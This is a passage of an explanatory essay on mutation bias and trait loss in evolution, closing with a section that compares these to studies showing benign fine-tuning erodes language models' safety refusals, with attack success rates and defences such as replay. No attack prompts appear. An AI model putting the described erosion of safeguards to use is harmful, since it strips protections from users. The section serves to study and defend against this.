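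*Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases* (Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2025) compares 14 species, mostly bacteria and other microbes, by matching 5,488 adaptive amino acid changes with separate measurements of each species' mutation bias. The ratio of transitions to transversions among new mutations varied about tenfold across the species.

Species in which a type of mutation was more common also tended to have more of it among their adaptive changes. The slope of this relationship was 0.71 across all six types of single-letter mutation, on the same scale as β. If the odds of a mutation type are ten times as high in one species as in another, this slope implies that its odds among adaptive changes are about five times as high. For transitions versus transversions alone, the slope was 0.82.

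The 95% confidence interval for the overall slope, 0.63 to 0.83, excludes both 0 and 1. Mutation rates therefore appear to have a strong but somewhat less than proportional influence, although errors in the measured rates would also lower the slope.

The sample is uneven, with a median of only 37 adaptive changes per species. But the overall slope stayed positive whichever single species Gitschlag and colleagues left out. The slope for A-to-C mutations did depend on *E. coli*, falling to about −0.1 without it.

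Dividing mutations into six types also hides much of the variation in their rates. Horton and Taylor cite measurements in *E. coli* showing that the efficiency of one repair system varies about 43-fold depending on the neighbouring DNA letters. The same research found that the growth medium and temperature affected which transitions were common in mutators. A bias measured in the laboratory therefore only approximates the bias a population had while it adapted.

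### Could transitions simply be more useful?

The excess of transitions could also arise if transversions were more harmful or less often useful, for example because they tended to put more disruptive amino acids into proteins. Selection would then favour transitions even if both types arose at the same rate per possible change. Biologists long assumed something like this, and in 2017 Lyons and Lauring attributed the excess in two RNA viruses to selection against transversions.

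When Stoltzfus and McCandlish published their survey, measurements showed little overall difference in fitness between transitions and transversions. They acknowledged that these measurements could not rule out a difference among the rare beneficial mutations, which are the ones that matter for adaptation. The later review by Cano and colleagues reports that the two types hardly differ among beneficial mutations, though transversions may more often be very harmful. In *E. coli*, Sane and colleagues found that transversions were more beneficial on average than transitions, which is the opposite of what the objection requires.

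Payne and colleagues found a particularly good test of mutation bias in tuberculosis. The amino acid methionine has only one codon, ATG. A transition can change it to ATA, and a transversion can change it to ATT or ATC. All three new codons encode isoleucine. Without a mutation bias, there should be one such transition for every two transversions among the resistance mutations. The two data sets instead contained 88 transitions to 49 transversions and 96 to 39, around four times the expected ratio. Selection on the protein cannot have caused this excess, because all three mutations change the protein in the same way.

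The comparison of 14 species also tests whether transitions are more useful in every species. If they were, all the species would have an excess of them, but the excess would not increase with the species' own mutation bias. To check this, Gitschlag and colleagues gave each type of mutation its own baseline, which absorbs any advantage that the type has in every species, and the slope was still 0.71.

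Svensson and Berger raise the possibility that each species' most common mutations also happen to be its most useful ones, in which case selection could still explain the result. Gitschlag and colleagues reply that mutation rates and selective advantages are not correlated where researchers have measured both. Only a few such data sets exist, and the rifampicin study has both measurements for just 11 mutations. Experiments that change the bias itself are more convincing on this point. When Horton and colleagues moved the hotspot, the preferred adaptation moved with it, although the proteins were the same.

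A mutation bias does not always prevail. Horton and Taylor note that mutation from G or C to A or T may predominate in all bacteria, yet some bacterial genomes remain rich in G and C. In the virus that causes COVID-19, selection appears to act against the letter U (RNA's counterpart of T), while mutation keeps producing more of it.

### Could neutral changes have contaminated the data?

The other main objection is that some changes only look adaptive. A neutral mutation can spread because it is in the same genome as a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. Neutral changes reflect mutation rates whether or not mutation bias affects adaptation, so a data set with many of them would produce a false result. In the 2022 study, Cano and colleagues acknowledged that their yeast and *E. coli* data probably contained some hitchhikers. The tuberculosis data contained few or none, because experiments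 had confirmed that the mutations caused resistance.

Silent mutations help to show how common hitchhikers are, because if many neutral changes were spreading, a good number should be silent. In a virus experiment that supplied more than half of the laboratory survey's repeated changes, all 241 differences from the original gene altered the protein. For *E. coli*, Gitschlag and colleagues found that only four silent changes would have met the criteria that 282 protein-altering changes met, and they calculate from this that about 3.6% of the protein-altering changes were neutral. In yeast, 202 protein-altering changes met the criteria, but no silent ones did.

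To allow for much worse contamination, they then removed up to 40% of the changes, in the proportions that mutation alone would produce, and repeated the analysis. The overall relationship between mutation bias and adaptation remained statistically significant. Some results for single types of mutation were less robust, and the result for A-to-C changes held only up to 10% contamination.

Contamination by false cases is a more serious concern for the natural cases in the 2017 survey than for the laboratory ones. Stoltzfus and McCandlish calculated that, even if every false case were a transition, about a quarter of the 55 distinct natural changes would have to be false to explain the excess of transitions, compared with more than half of the laboratory changes. They considered that many false natural cases unlikely because each change had its own supporting evidence, but they were less confident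 about the natural cases than about the laboratory ones.

### What the surveys leave out

We cannot use a survey of this kind, however well done, to estimate how often adaptation depends on new mutations. Stoltzfus and McCandlish included only changes that appeared to have arisen separately in each lineage, and they excluded variants inherited from a common ancestor. Their data therefore leave out cases of selection acting on old variation, which the sceptics consider the usual route to adaptation. The transition excess is still good evidence about adaptations that use new mutations.

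The surveys also over-represent adaptations that involve one or a few changes of large effect, because researchers can identify these in a protein. Gitschlag and colleagues say their results are not directly relevant to how strongly mutation bias affects traits that depend on many genes.

Nearly all the evidence concerns which DNA changes produce an adaptation, and it seldom shows that mutation bias changed the direction in which a visible trait evolved. The 2017 survey could hardly have shown this, because it collected cases in which separate lineages had evolved the same trait. Tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug whether the mutation responsible is a transition or a transversion, and Horton's bacteria regained the ability to swim with or without the hotspot.

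Sometimes which mutation occurs does affect another trait. Flanagan and colleagues took 21 mutants that lacked the hotspot and had regained swimming on rich medium, and moved them to minimal medium, where 17 did not swim. Most of these 17 had mutations in *glnA*, a gene that bacteria need in order to use ammonium. The hotspot mutant could swim on both media. The mutation rate at one site thus affected whether the bacteria could swim in an environment they had not yet encountered, even though they had all regained swimming on the rich medium where they evolved.

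## Loss of traits that selection no longer maintains

A trait that no longer affects fitness should show what mutation does without selection. Haldane expected useless organs to shrink because most mutations that affect an organ reduce it. The eyes of beetles living in a dark cave should decay for the same reason.

However, selection may also favour the loss of a trait. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes relaxed selection, in which the pressure that maintained a trait weakens or disappears, from reversed selection, in which the trait becomes a disadvantage. A useless eye is under relaxed selection if it is harmless, and under reversed selection if it uses energy that a hungry beetle needs. According to Lahti (2009), Darwin recognized that selection for saving energy would tend to reduce useless traits,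 whereas his contemporary George Romanes put more weight on the end of the selection that had maintained them.

### How fast an unused trait should decay

Let u be the probability per generation that a mutation disables a trait that still works. This is the two-state model with no selection and almost no recovery. After t generations, the share of lineages in which the trait still works is

(1 − u)^t ≈ e^(−ut)

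so half of them have lost it after 0.69/u generations.

Population size does not affect this pace. A population of N individuals with one copy of each gene produces N·u broken versions per generation. If they are neutral, each has a 1/N chance of fixation, so broken versions that will eventually take over arise at a rate of N·u/N, or u.

In *Bacillus*, a group of soil bacteria, each DNA letter changes to another at a rate of about 3.35 in ten billion per generation (Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon, 2026, *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*). Suppose that a gene has 1,000 letters and that one change in ten disables it. Then u, the rate of disabling mutations, is about one in 30 million per generation, and the gene has a half-life of about 21 million generations. Repair usually requires changing one particular letter back, which is about 300 times less likely than a disabling mutation,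 so mutation is strongly biased toward loss of the gene, although the loss is very slow.

A trait that needs many genes is lost faster, because one broken gene may be enough to disable it. *Bacillus subtilis* uses roughly 200 genes, about 5% of its genome, to make spores. If all of them were essential, half of all lineages would lose the ability within about 100,000 generations. Karakoç and colleagues cite models in which neutral decay takes up to about 100 million generations, long enough at the rates above to break more than 95% of the genes. The time to loss therefore depends greatly on whether "loss" means that the trait has stopped working or that its genes have decayed.

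### Mutation-accumulation lines

Mutation-accumulation experiments relax selection on nearly all traits at once by breeding each generation from only one or two parents. *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena* explains that researchers can estimate how often harmful mutations arise, and how much harm each does, from the average decline in fitness and the differences among lines.

If harmful mutations arise at rate U per genome per generation and each lowers fitness by a, average fitness falls by U·a per generation and the variance among lines grows by U·a². Dividing the growth in variance by the decline in fitness gives a, and dividing the square of the decline by the growth in variance gives U. For example, if fitness falls by 0.1% per generation and the variance grows by 0.00001, each mutation lowers fitness by 1% and one genome in ten acquires a harmful mutation each generation. These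 estimates are rough because real mutations have unequal effects. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, most mutations in such experiments change fitness by less than 1%, almost always for the worse, but rare severe ones can raise the average harm to between 1% and 10%.

*Spontaneous Mutation Accumulation in Multiple Strains of the Green Alga, Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* reports that the alga's maximum growth rate fell by 0.000035 units per generation in one assay and by 0.000013 in another. Such declines can continue for hundreds of generations. In *Invariance (?) of Mutational Parameters for Relative Fitness Over 400 Generations*, Matsuba, Lewis and colleagues (2012) took ten nematode lines that had accumulated mutations for 250 generations, five with high fitness and five with low, and continued them for another 150. On average, fitness kept declining at similar rates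 in the two groups.

Some experiments find no decline in fitness. In *Fitness Effects of Spontaneous Mutations in Picoeukaryotic Marine Green Algae*, most lines from three of four species showed no decline after about 265 generations. Mutation may have been too slow to produce a measurable one. The lowest rate consistent with the data is about 0.0037 mutations per genome per generation, or about one per line over the whole experiment. If each mutation reduces fitness by 1% to 10%, fitness falls by only 0.004% to 0.04% per generation.

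The evidence from thale cress, a small weed, is more mixed. *The effect of induced mutations on quantitative traits in Arabidopsis thaliana* cites earlier studies in which between a third and a half of the mutation-accumulation lines were fitter than their founder. But when researchers used a chemical to cause many more mutations, 19 of 20 lines did worse than the founder in the field. The difference was much smaller in a growth room, so experiments in easy conditions can miss much of the damage.

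These experiments measure the effect of mutation when selection is almost absent, but in many populations selection only weakens. *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* raises this possibility for captive animals and for people with better living conditions and health care, and notes that harmful variants would eventually settle at a higher frequency. By the u/s formula, a fall in the disadvantage s from 1% to 0.1% raises that frequency tenfold, but the first half of the rise would take about 690 generations.

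### Telling mutational decay from selected loss

Selection can remove a trait far faster than mutation alone. Suppose one cell in a population of a million gains a 10% advantage by losing a trait. If its lineage doesn't die out by chance early on, its descendants make up half the population after about 145 generations. The table lists this difference in speed along with other evidence that biologists use.

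| Evidence | Expected from mutation alone | Expected if selection favours loss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1/u generations, whatever the population size | Often much faster, especially in large populations |
| Separate populations | Lose the trait at scattered times, through varied mutations | Lose it at similar times, often through the same genes |
| Mutation rate | Mutators lose more | Rapid loss even at normal mutation rates |
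| Cost of the trait | No effect on the pace | Faster loss where the trait costs more |
| DNA sequence | Protein-altering changes build up as fast as silent ones | Little variation around the favoured mutation |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Separate populations can also change in the same way because of a mutational hotspot, as Horton's swimming bacteria did. The evidence about cost is harder to explain by mutation. In *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, Hall and Colegrave let *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve in uniform environments where swimming was useless. Swimming ability decayed at different rates in different environments, as they expected if the cost of keeping it varied.

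### Spores that bacteria no longer need

*B. subtilis* survives starvation by turning into a spore, a dormant cell that resists heat and radiation. Karakoç and colleagues report that making a spore takes 8 to 10 hours, enough time for a growing cell to divide at least eight times, and that the process becomes irreversible after about two hours. If a researcher supplies fresh food regularly, cells that have started making spores lose time that other cells spend dividing. Regular feeding can therefore select against spore formation as well as relax the selection that maintained it.

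In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) moved several populations to fresh medium 11 times. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling, and behaviour and genes changed in parallel across the populations. Even if each transfer allowed 20 doublings, the first four would be only 80 generations. At the mutation rate estimated above, about one cell in 2,000 would have lost the ability to form spores by then, so mutation alone is much too slow to explain the decline.

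A longer experiment led to a different conclusion. *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in the Loss of Sporulation* (Maughan et al., 2007) analysed five populations that had evolved for 6,000 generations with no need for spores. Mutational decay was enough to explain the loss of sporulation in four, and there was evidence that selection had helped in only one. But at the normal mutation rate assumed above, only about 4% of cells would lose the ability to form spores in 6,000 generations, so decay could explain the loss only if disabling mutations arose much more often, as they do in mutators.

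The same species can also lose the ability to make its own nutrients. *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis* (2006) reports that every population lost the ability to grow on a minimal medium. Selection caused the loss in one of the two environments. The loss was just as complete in the other, but the researchers could not determine its cause.

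The genes that mutate can also provide evidence. *Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* compares laboratory lineages of a related bacterium that military researchers once used as a harmless stand-in for a biological weapon. Nine of the 38 mutations affected genes that control spore formation or the end of growth. Regulatory genes of every kind make up less than 5% of *B. subtilis* genes, so chance alone would produce about two such mutations.

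Karakoç and colleagues ask whether selection would remove spore genes even in cells that never use them. They estimate that making a spore and reviving it takes nearly ten billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or about 10% of the cell's energy budget. A cell that never makes spores does not pay this cost, but it still has to copy the unused DNA each time it divides. Deleting the DNA saves a little energy. They compare how often such deletions should become fixed with how often neutral single-letter changes should:

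ratio = S/(1 − e^(−S)) × (deletion rate/substitution rate)

Here S is twice the effective population size times the advantage of the deletion. Deletions arise at a rate of 1.2 per ten billion sites per generation, so the ratio is 0.36 when they have no advantage. The ratio exceeds 1 when S is above about 2.6. By their estimate, deletions of about 1,000 letters, the length of a typical gene, pass this threshold.

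This makes it plausible that selection favors the loss of even a silent gene, which weakens the assumption that unused genes are neutral. But it is a calculation of what selection could do, and it holds only if the saved energy goes into faster growth. Karakoç and colleagues conclude that selection acts alongside neutral decay.

### Unused functions in Lenski's *E. coli*

Since 1988, Richard Lenski and colleagues have grown 12 populations of *E. coli* in a simple medium with glucose as the only sugar. The bacteria no longer need to digest other foods, and they have become worse at using many of them.

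Cooper and Lenski examined the populations in 2000, after 20,000 generations. *The problem of mediocre generalists* recounts that many losses had occurred early, soon after the bacteria began to improve on glucose. If random damage was the cause, populations that had become mutators should have lost more than the others, but they had not. Cooper and Lenski therefore favoured antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that helps in one environment does harm in another. On this explanation, selection favoured mutations that improved growth on glucose, and those mutations also caused the losses.

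In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) retested the bacteria at 50,000 generations, using a different growth assay and more nutrients. By then the mutators had declined more than the other populations, and Leiby and Marx attributed most of the specialization to mutation accumulation. They also found that some populations had improved on nutrients that were not present during the experiment.

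The change in verdict makes sense because neutral decay is slow. With the *Bacillus* figures, mutation would break fewer than one in 500 unused genes over 50,000 generations in a population with a normal mutation rate, and about 15% of them in a population whose rate was 100 times as high throughout. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepts that the balance changed over time, and describes most of the early changes as side effects of selection that improved growth in some conditions and reduced it in others. So mutation accumulation is a good explanation for the late losses in mutators, but a poor one for early losses in populations with normal mutation rates.

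Resistance to antibiotics, which these bacteria never encountered, shows a similar early decline. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* covers 15 drugs at 2,000 and 50,000 generations. Clear losses of resistance were ten times as common as clear gains. Most of the change had occurred by generation 2,000, when chance mutations would have broken few unused genes.

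### Eyes and pigment in cavefish

Many cavefish are blind and pale, and biologists long attributed this to mutation without selection. In *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates*, Policarpo, Fumey and colleagues (2020) looked for disabling mutations in the genomes of two Cuban species. The eyeless *Lucifuga dentata* had such mutations in 19 of 76 vision genes, and the small-eyed *Lucifuga gibarensis* had them in five. Three related surface fish had at most one.

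They then asked how many of the 76 genes in *L. dentata* were no longer maintained by selection. If disabling mutations fall on such genes at random, their distribution depends on how many of these genes there are. The table compares the observed distribution of 22 disabling mutations with the distribution expected if every gene were equally likely to mutate.

| Disabling mutations in a gene | Genes observed | Expected if all 76 genes are free to decay | Expected if only 19 are |
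|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 57 | 63 |
| One | 16 | 17 | 7 |
| Two | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Three or more | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The observed distribution closely matches what random damage to all 76 genes would produce. Policarpo and colleagues found the best fit with at least 60 genes unprotected by selection in the blind species, but only about 15 in the small-eyed one, which presumably still uses its eyes. This is strong evidence that selection no longer maintains most vision genes in *L. dentata*. It does not show what first reduced the eyes, since vision genes would also become useless if selection had removed the eyes for another reason.

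Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish*, found relaxed selection on pigment genes in the Chinese cavefish *Triplophysa rosa*. They measured selection by dividing the rate of protein-altering changes by the rate of silent ones, adjusting for the number of possible changes of each kind. This ratio is near 1 if selection does not act on changes to the protein and well below 1 if it removes most of them. For genes used mainly for pigment, the ratio averaged 0.55 in the cavefish and 0.25 in a surface relative. For pigment genes that also have other functions, the two species did not differ significantly.

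When Zhang and colleagues combined the pigment-only genes, the ratio was 0.413 in the cavefish and 0.215 in the surface fish. If the ratio in the cavefish lineage was 0.215 while pigment mattered and 1 afterwards, pigment must have been useless for the last 25% of the lineage's 21.3 million years, or about 5.4 million years. The team suggests this may be an upper bound because it assumes complete neutrality. But if selection had continued to remove some changes, the same arithmetic implies that it relaxed even earlier.

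The best evidence that selection can cause trait loss comes from the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, which has both surface and cave populations. In *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023) sequenced 248 fish from 18 caves and eight surface sites and found that at least two separate surface lineages had colonized caves. They searched for selective sweeps. When selection spreads a mutation quickly, the neighbouring DNA spreads with it, which leaves a stretch of the genome with unusually little variation.

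About 21% of the genome showed signs of selection in cave populations, compared with 14% in surface populations. Genes with sweeps only in caves included more genes for eye development and responses to light than expected by chance, and the two lineages shared 30% of the selected genes. The timing also fits selection better than steady decay, which would have spread the losses over the whole period since the fish entered the caves. They entered 160,000 to 190,000 generations ago, and the average age of the selected variants was 150,000 to 190,000 generations. Variants linked to lost traits were no younger than those linked to improved metabolism or other senses.

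Like a selective sweep, a small founding population can leave little variation and may make many variants appear to date from the same time. Moran and colleagues allowed for past changes in population size when they searched for sweeps. A sweep near an eye gene does not show that blindness itself was useful, because the gene may have another function or lie close to the true target of selection. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that separating direct selection from these indirect effects remains difficult.

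The two genome studies don't necessarily disagree about the tetra. Policarpo and colleagues found a disabling mutation in only one of 85 vision genes in fish from one cave, but they counted only damage to the protein-coding part of a gene, and an eye can also degenerate because of changes in when or where genes are active. One broken gene is also consistent with decay, which should have broken one or two of the 85 in so short a time, assuming a mutation rate of roughly one in a million per gene per generation and that one mutation in ten is disabling. The evidence for selection is therefore fairly strong in the tetra, while most of the broken vision genes in the older *L. dentata* seem to have been broken by mutation after they had become useless.

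### Why some unused traits persist

Some apparently useless genes last much longer than these rates suggest because they are still useful elsewhere in the body. In *L. dentata*, none of the 36 genes for the daily body clock had a disabling mutation, and only eight of 237 pigment genes did, compared with six of 230 in a surface relative. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vitamin C. Humans and some other primates cannot make it because the gene for the last step is broken, but the genes for the earlier steps remain intact because the body needs them for other processes.

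Much of the ability to make a lost structure can persist if the structure shared genes with other traits. Birds have no teeth but retain the early signals for making them, probably because feathers and scales depend on similar signals. Researchers have induced chickens to begin growing teeth, but the teeth lack enamel and dentine, and the bird genes for those materials appear to have decayed.

Behaviour often outlasts the physical traits that went with it. Rayner and colleagues describe Californian ground squirrels whose ancestors had lived without dangerous snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years. The squirrels still showed some defences against snakes and were wary of snake-like sticks, although their resistance to venom had declined. A defence that an animal seldom uses reduces its fitness very little, and the nerves that control it may also serve other behaviour. Some cases are too recent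 to be strong evidence of persistence. Guppies moved to a stream with few predators still schooled after 16 years, but that was only about 50 generations.

### Different causes of similar losses

Mutation can influence how a trait disappears even when selection favours the loss. Moran and colleagues found that genes that had evolved repeatedly in separate cave lineages were longer than average, mainly because of genes in which each lineage had acquired its own mutation. This is an example of arrival bias, because longer genes have more places where a useful mutation can occur.

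When insects and other arthropods lose sexual reproduction, male and female sexual traits lose their function at the same time, so their decay can be usefully compared. Forni and colleagues report that male traits, which the all-female populations no longer express, decay gradually through neutral mutations. Female traits decay faster, because females still develop them and doing so may reduce their fitness. Knowing only that a trait has decayed is therefore not enough to tell whether neutral mutation or selection against the trait was responsible. The same ambiguity would arise if the safety of AI models declined as people modified them and chose among them.

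## Fine-tuning experiments: does further training weaken safety more often than it strengthens it?

In controlled experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on harmless data and compare its safety before and after. Nobody chooses among the resulting models, so any decline in safety must come from the training itself. Mutation-accumulation experiments in biology work in much the same way.

Most of these experiments measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A typical request is for help with a crime, which a safe model would usually refuse.

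### Three measures of a bias

Let h be a model's attack success rate before fine-tuning and h′ its rate afterwards. The average change, E(h′ − h), is positive if fine-tuning weakens safety on average. It corresponds to the transmission term of the Price equation, and most papers report only this average. But the average change can be positive even when most runs make the model safer. If eight runs in ten lower the attack success rate by 2 points and the other two raise it by 33, the average is a rise of 5 points.

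The share of runs that weaken safety is closer to what biologists mean by a mutation bias, but we also need the chance that a later run restores safety in a model that has lost it. These two numbers correspond to u and v in the two-state model, so their ratio determines what share of models would end up degraded without selection.

All three numbers have to come from benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on data that contain nothing harmful and are not meant to alter safety. Results from deliberately training a model to refuse more are not evidence about the bias.

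### The basic finding

For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). Other teams have since found the same in many text models, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input.

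The damage depends on the task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned copies of it on three kinds of harmless data. The attack success rate, averaged over three tests, was 66.0% after training on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 46.4% after Python code, and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative (SST2). Labelling reviews may do little damage because it hardly changes how a model answers open questions.

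In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 256 examples of extra safety training can be enough to stop a model from complying with the harmful requests in a test called HEx-PHI. They tested three versions each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, models of seven to eight billion parameters: the model as released, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with about 10,000. The released models complied with 6.2% and 7.3% of the requests, and the versions with extra safety training complied with none.

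The team then fine-tuned each version on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. Attack success rates that had been 0% rose to between 59.6% and 85.7%, and the rates for the models as released rose to between 63.6% and 75.4%. Another method of safety training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, gave no more protection. The attack success rate for a Llama model trained that way rose from 0% to 67.0%.

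Guo and colleagues tested whether models easily lose anything they learned recently, which could help explain why they lose safety training. They taught separate copies of Llama and Qwen to answer science questions and questions about news articles, then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples. Science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Scores on the news questions fell from 46.2 to 39.8 in Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 in Qwen. These losses were much smaller than the loss of refusal.

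Fine-tuning reduced general knowledge more than this comparison suggests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%, the released Llama model scored 68.6% before fine-tuning, 55.0% after 100 examples and 28.0% after 5,000. Few developers would release a model that had lost this much knowledge, so these runs are better evidence of what fine-tuning can do than of what it usually does to the models people share.

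### Gentler training

The results above from Guo and colleagues come from full-parameter fine-tuning, which can adjust every number in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less computing power because it keeps those numbers fixed and trains a small added set. With LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rates of the four versions that began at 0% to between 0.1% and 24.5%. The two models as released became slightly safer, with their rates falling from 6.2% to 2.4% and from 7.3% to 4.5%.

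This protection weakened with more data. After 5,000 examples, all six versions were less safe than at the start, with attack success rates between 9.1% and 58.8%. The released Llama model's rate reached 44.8%, while its exam score fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. This result is more worrying for real-world models than the dramatic ones, because a developer who checked only usefulness would see little wrong.

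*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used LoRA, with 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly and three safety tests. On DirectHarm4, all three models became less safe. Llama 3, for instance, went from 12.75% to about 37%. But on HEx-PHI, two of the three became slightly safer. The HEx-PHI figures for Alpaca and Dolly are identical in every model, so one set of results may have been printed twice. With 10,000 examples, training clearly weakened safety. Llama 3.1 went from 11% to 62% on DirectHarm4 after training on Alpaca, and to 81% after training on Dolly.

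The table counts how often safety fell. Each comparison is one starting model, one data set and one safety test.

| Experiment | Harmless examples | Comparisons in which safety fell |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, full-parameter | 100 | 12 of 12 |
| Guo and colleagues, full-parameter | 5,000 | 6 of 6 |
| Guo and colleagues, LoRA | 100 | 4 of 6 |
| Guo and colleagues, LoRA | 5,000 | 6 of 6 |
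| Fraser and colleagues, LoRA | 14,624 | 4 of 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, LoRA, random data | 1,000 | 14 of 18 |
| Zhang and colleagues, LoRA, selected data | 1,000 | 2 of 18 |

Apart from the selected data, this looks like a strong bias, but some models had little or no room to improve. A model with an attack success rate of 0% cannot become safer by this measure, and one at 7% can improve by at most 7 points but worsen by up to 93. Similarly, a trait already at its maximum cannot increase. All four versions that became less safe after LoRA training on 100 examples had started at 0%.

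A fairer test, which these studies did not run, would start with models that comply with about half of harmful requests and measure whether training on harmless data raises or lowers that rate. The low starting point cannot fully explain the results, though, because a process with no preferred direction would be unlikely to raise a model's compliance from 6% to 75%.

### Harmless data that make a model safer

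The last row of the table shows that fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken safety. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that estimates, before training, how far each example would push a model towards complying with requests in general. When they fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores, the fine-tuned model was safer than the original in 16 of 18 comparisons. Llama 3.1 went from 11% to 0.75% on DirectHarm4 after training on selected Alpaca examples. The examples most likely to weaken safety tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, which fits the small effect of film reviews in Alssum and colleagues' experiments.

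This only partly refutes the bias. The filter needs sample refusals and harmful answers to work from, and someone has to decide to use it, so the selected data are closer to directed mutation than to an ordinary side effect. When the team used the filter as a cautious developer might, removing the worst fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 ended at 32.5% on DirectHarm4. That is about half the damage of unfiltered training, but still three times the model's original rate.

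Selecting training examples for safety also seems to help less when the fine-tuning is more aggressive. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety according to two earlier methods, but full-parameter fine-tuning on them still produced attack success rates above 52%.

Fraser and colleagues found another kind of data that does little harm. They had a small Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Safety fell much less than with the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it improved after one pass but ended slightly below where it began. The fine-tuning procedure was the same in both cases, so the damage must come mainly from what is new to the model in the original answers.

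The size of the bias depends on which data people use for fine-tuning. Training on mathematics problems and on film reviews, both harmless, led to attack success rates that differed tenfold. The experiments cover a narrow range of data, and Alpaca and Dolly appear in nearly all of them.

### How reliable are the scores?

To test the measurements themselves, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two data sets, making five passes through the data. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every pairing of model and data set.

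The exact scores were much less stable. After four passes through Dolly, the small Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly, and the Llama models scored worse on average when they generated text with more randomness. A nine-point gap hardly matters when fine-tuning has raised the rate far above its starting level, but it can mislead anyone who compares two methods of protection using one run of each.

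Different tests can also give different estimates of how much safety a model has lost. Guo and colleagues repeated part of their work with a test called StrongREJECT. A released model complied with 55% of harmful requests, extra safety training cut this to 10%, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised it back to 53%. By this measure, fine-tuning only cancelled the extra training. On HEx-PHI, the same sequence left models complying with 60% to 68% of harmful requests, roughly ten times the rate of the models as released.

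Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, average seven tests because they consider any single test an unreliable summary of safety. They also count separately how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. This is sensible, because a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

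### Can safety come back?

None of these experiments tests whether a model that has lost its refusals regains them after another round of ordinary fine-tuning on different data. The third measure of the bias is therefore almost unknown, although the long-run balance depends on it as much as on the rate of loss.

Some indirect evidence suggests that more of the same data does not restore safety. In the runs by Fraser and colleagues, further passes through the same data left the models as harmful as before or made them worse. Guo and colleagues found somewhat lower attack success rates after 5,000 examples than after 100 in five of six full-parameter comparisons, but the difference was never more than 11 points, and it may arise because a model that has forgotten most of what it knew is worse at helping with anything. Different data might restore safety, since some harmless data sets lowered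 attack success rates, but those runs all began with fairly safe models.

Deliberately restoring safety is comparatively easy. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, 10 safety examples were enough to return the models to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Scores on general tests mostly did not fall. However, a model that had learned to refuse nearly everything would also score 0%, and tests of general knowledge would not necessarily detect this.

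Developers can also prevent much of the loss. Alssum and colleagues treat it as forgetting and borrow from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Their most consistent method mixes stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the task data, into the new training and penalizes the model for departing from its earlier responses to them. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning.

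| Task | Attack success rate, ordinary | Attack success rate, with replay | Task score, ordinary | Task score, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Code | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7 | 18.9 |

Another method needs no stored safety examples. It keeps the model's internal responses to the new data close to what they were before fine-tuning, and it held attack success rates between 2.1% and 4.3%. Merging the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from worked less well, with an attack success rate of 16.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

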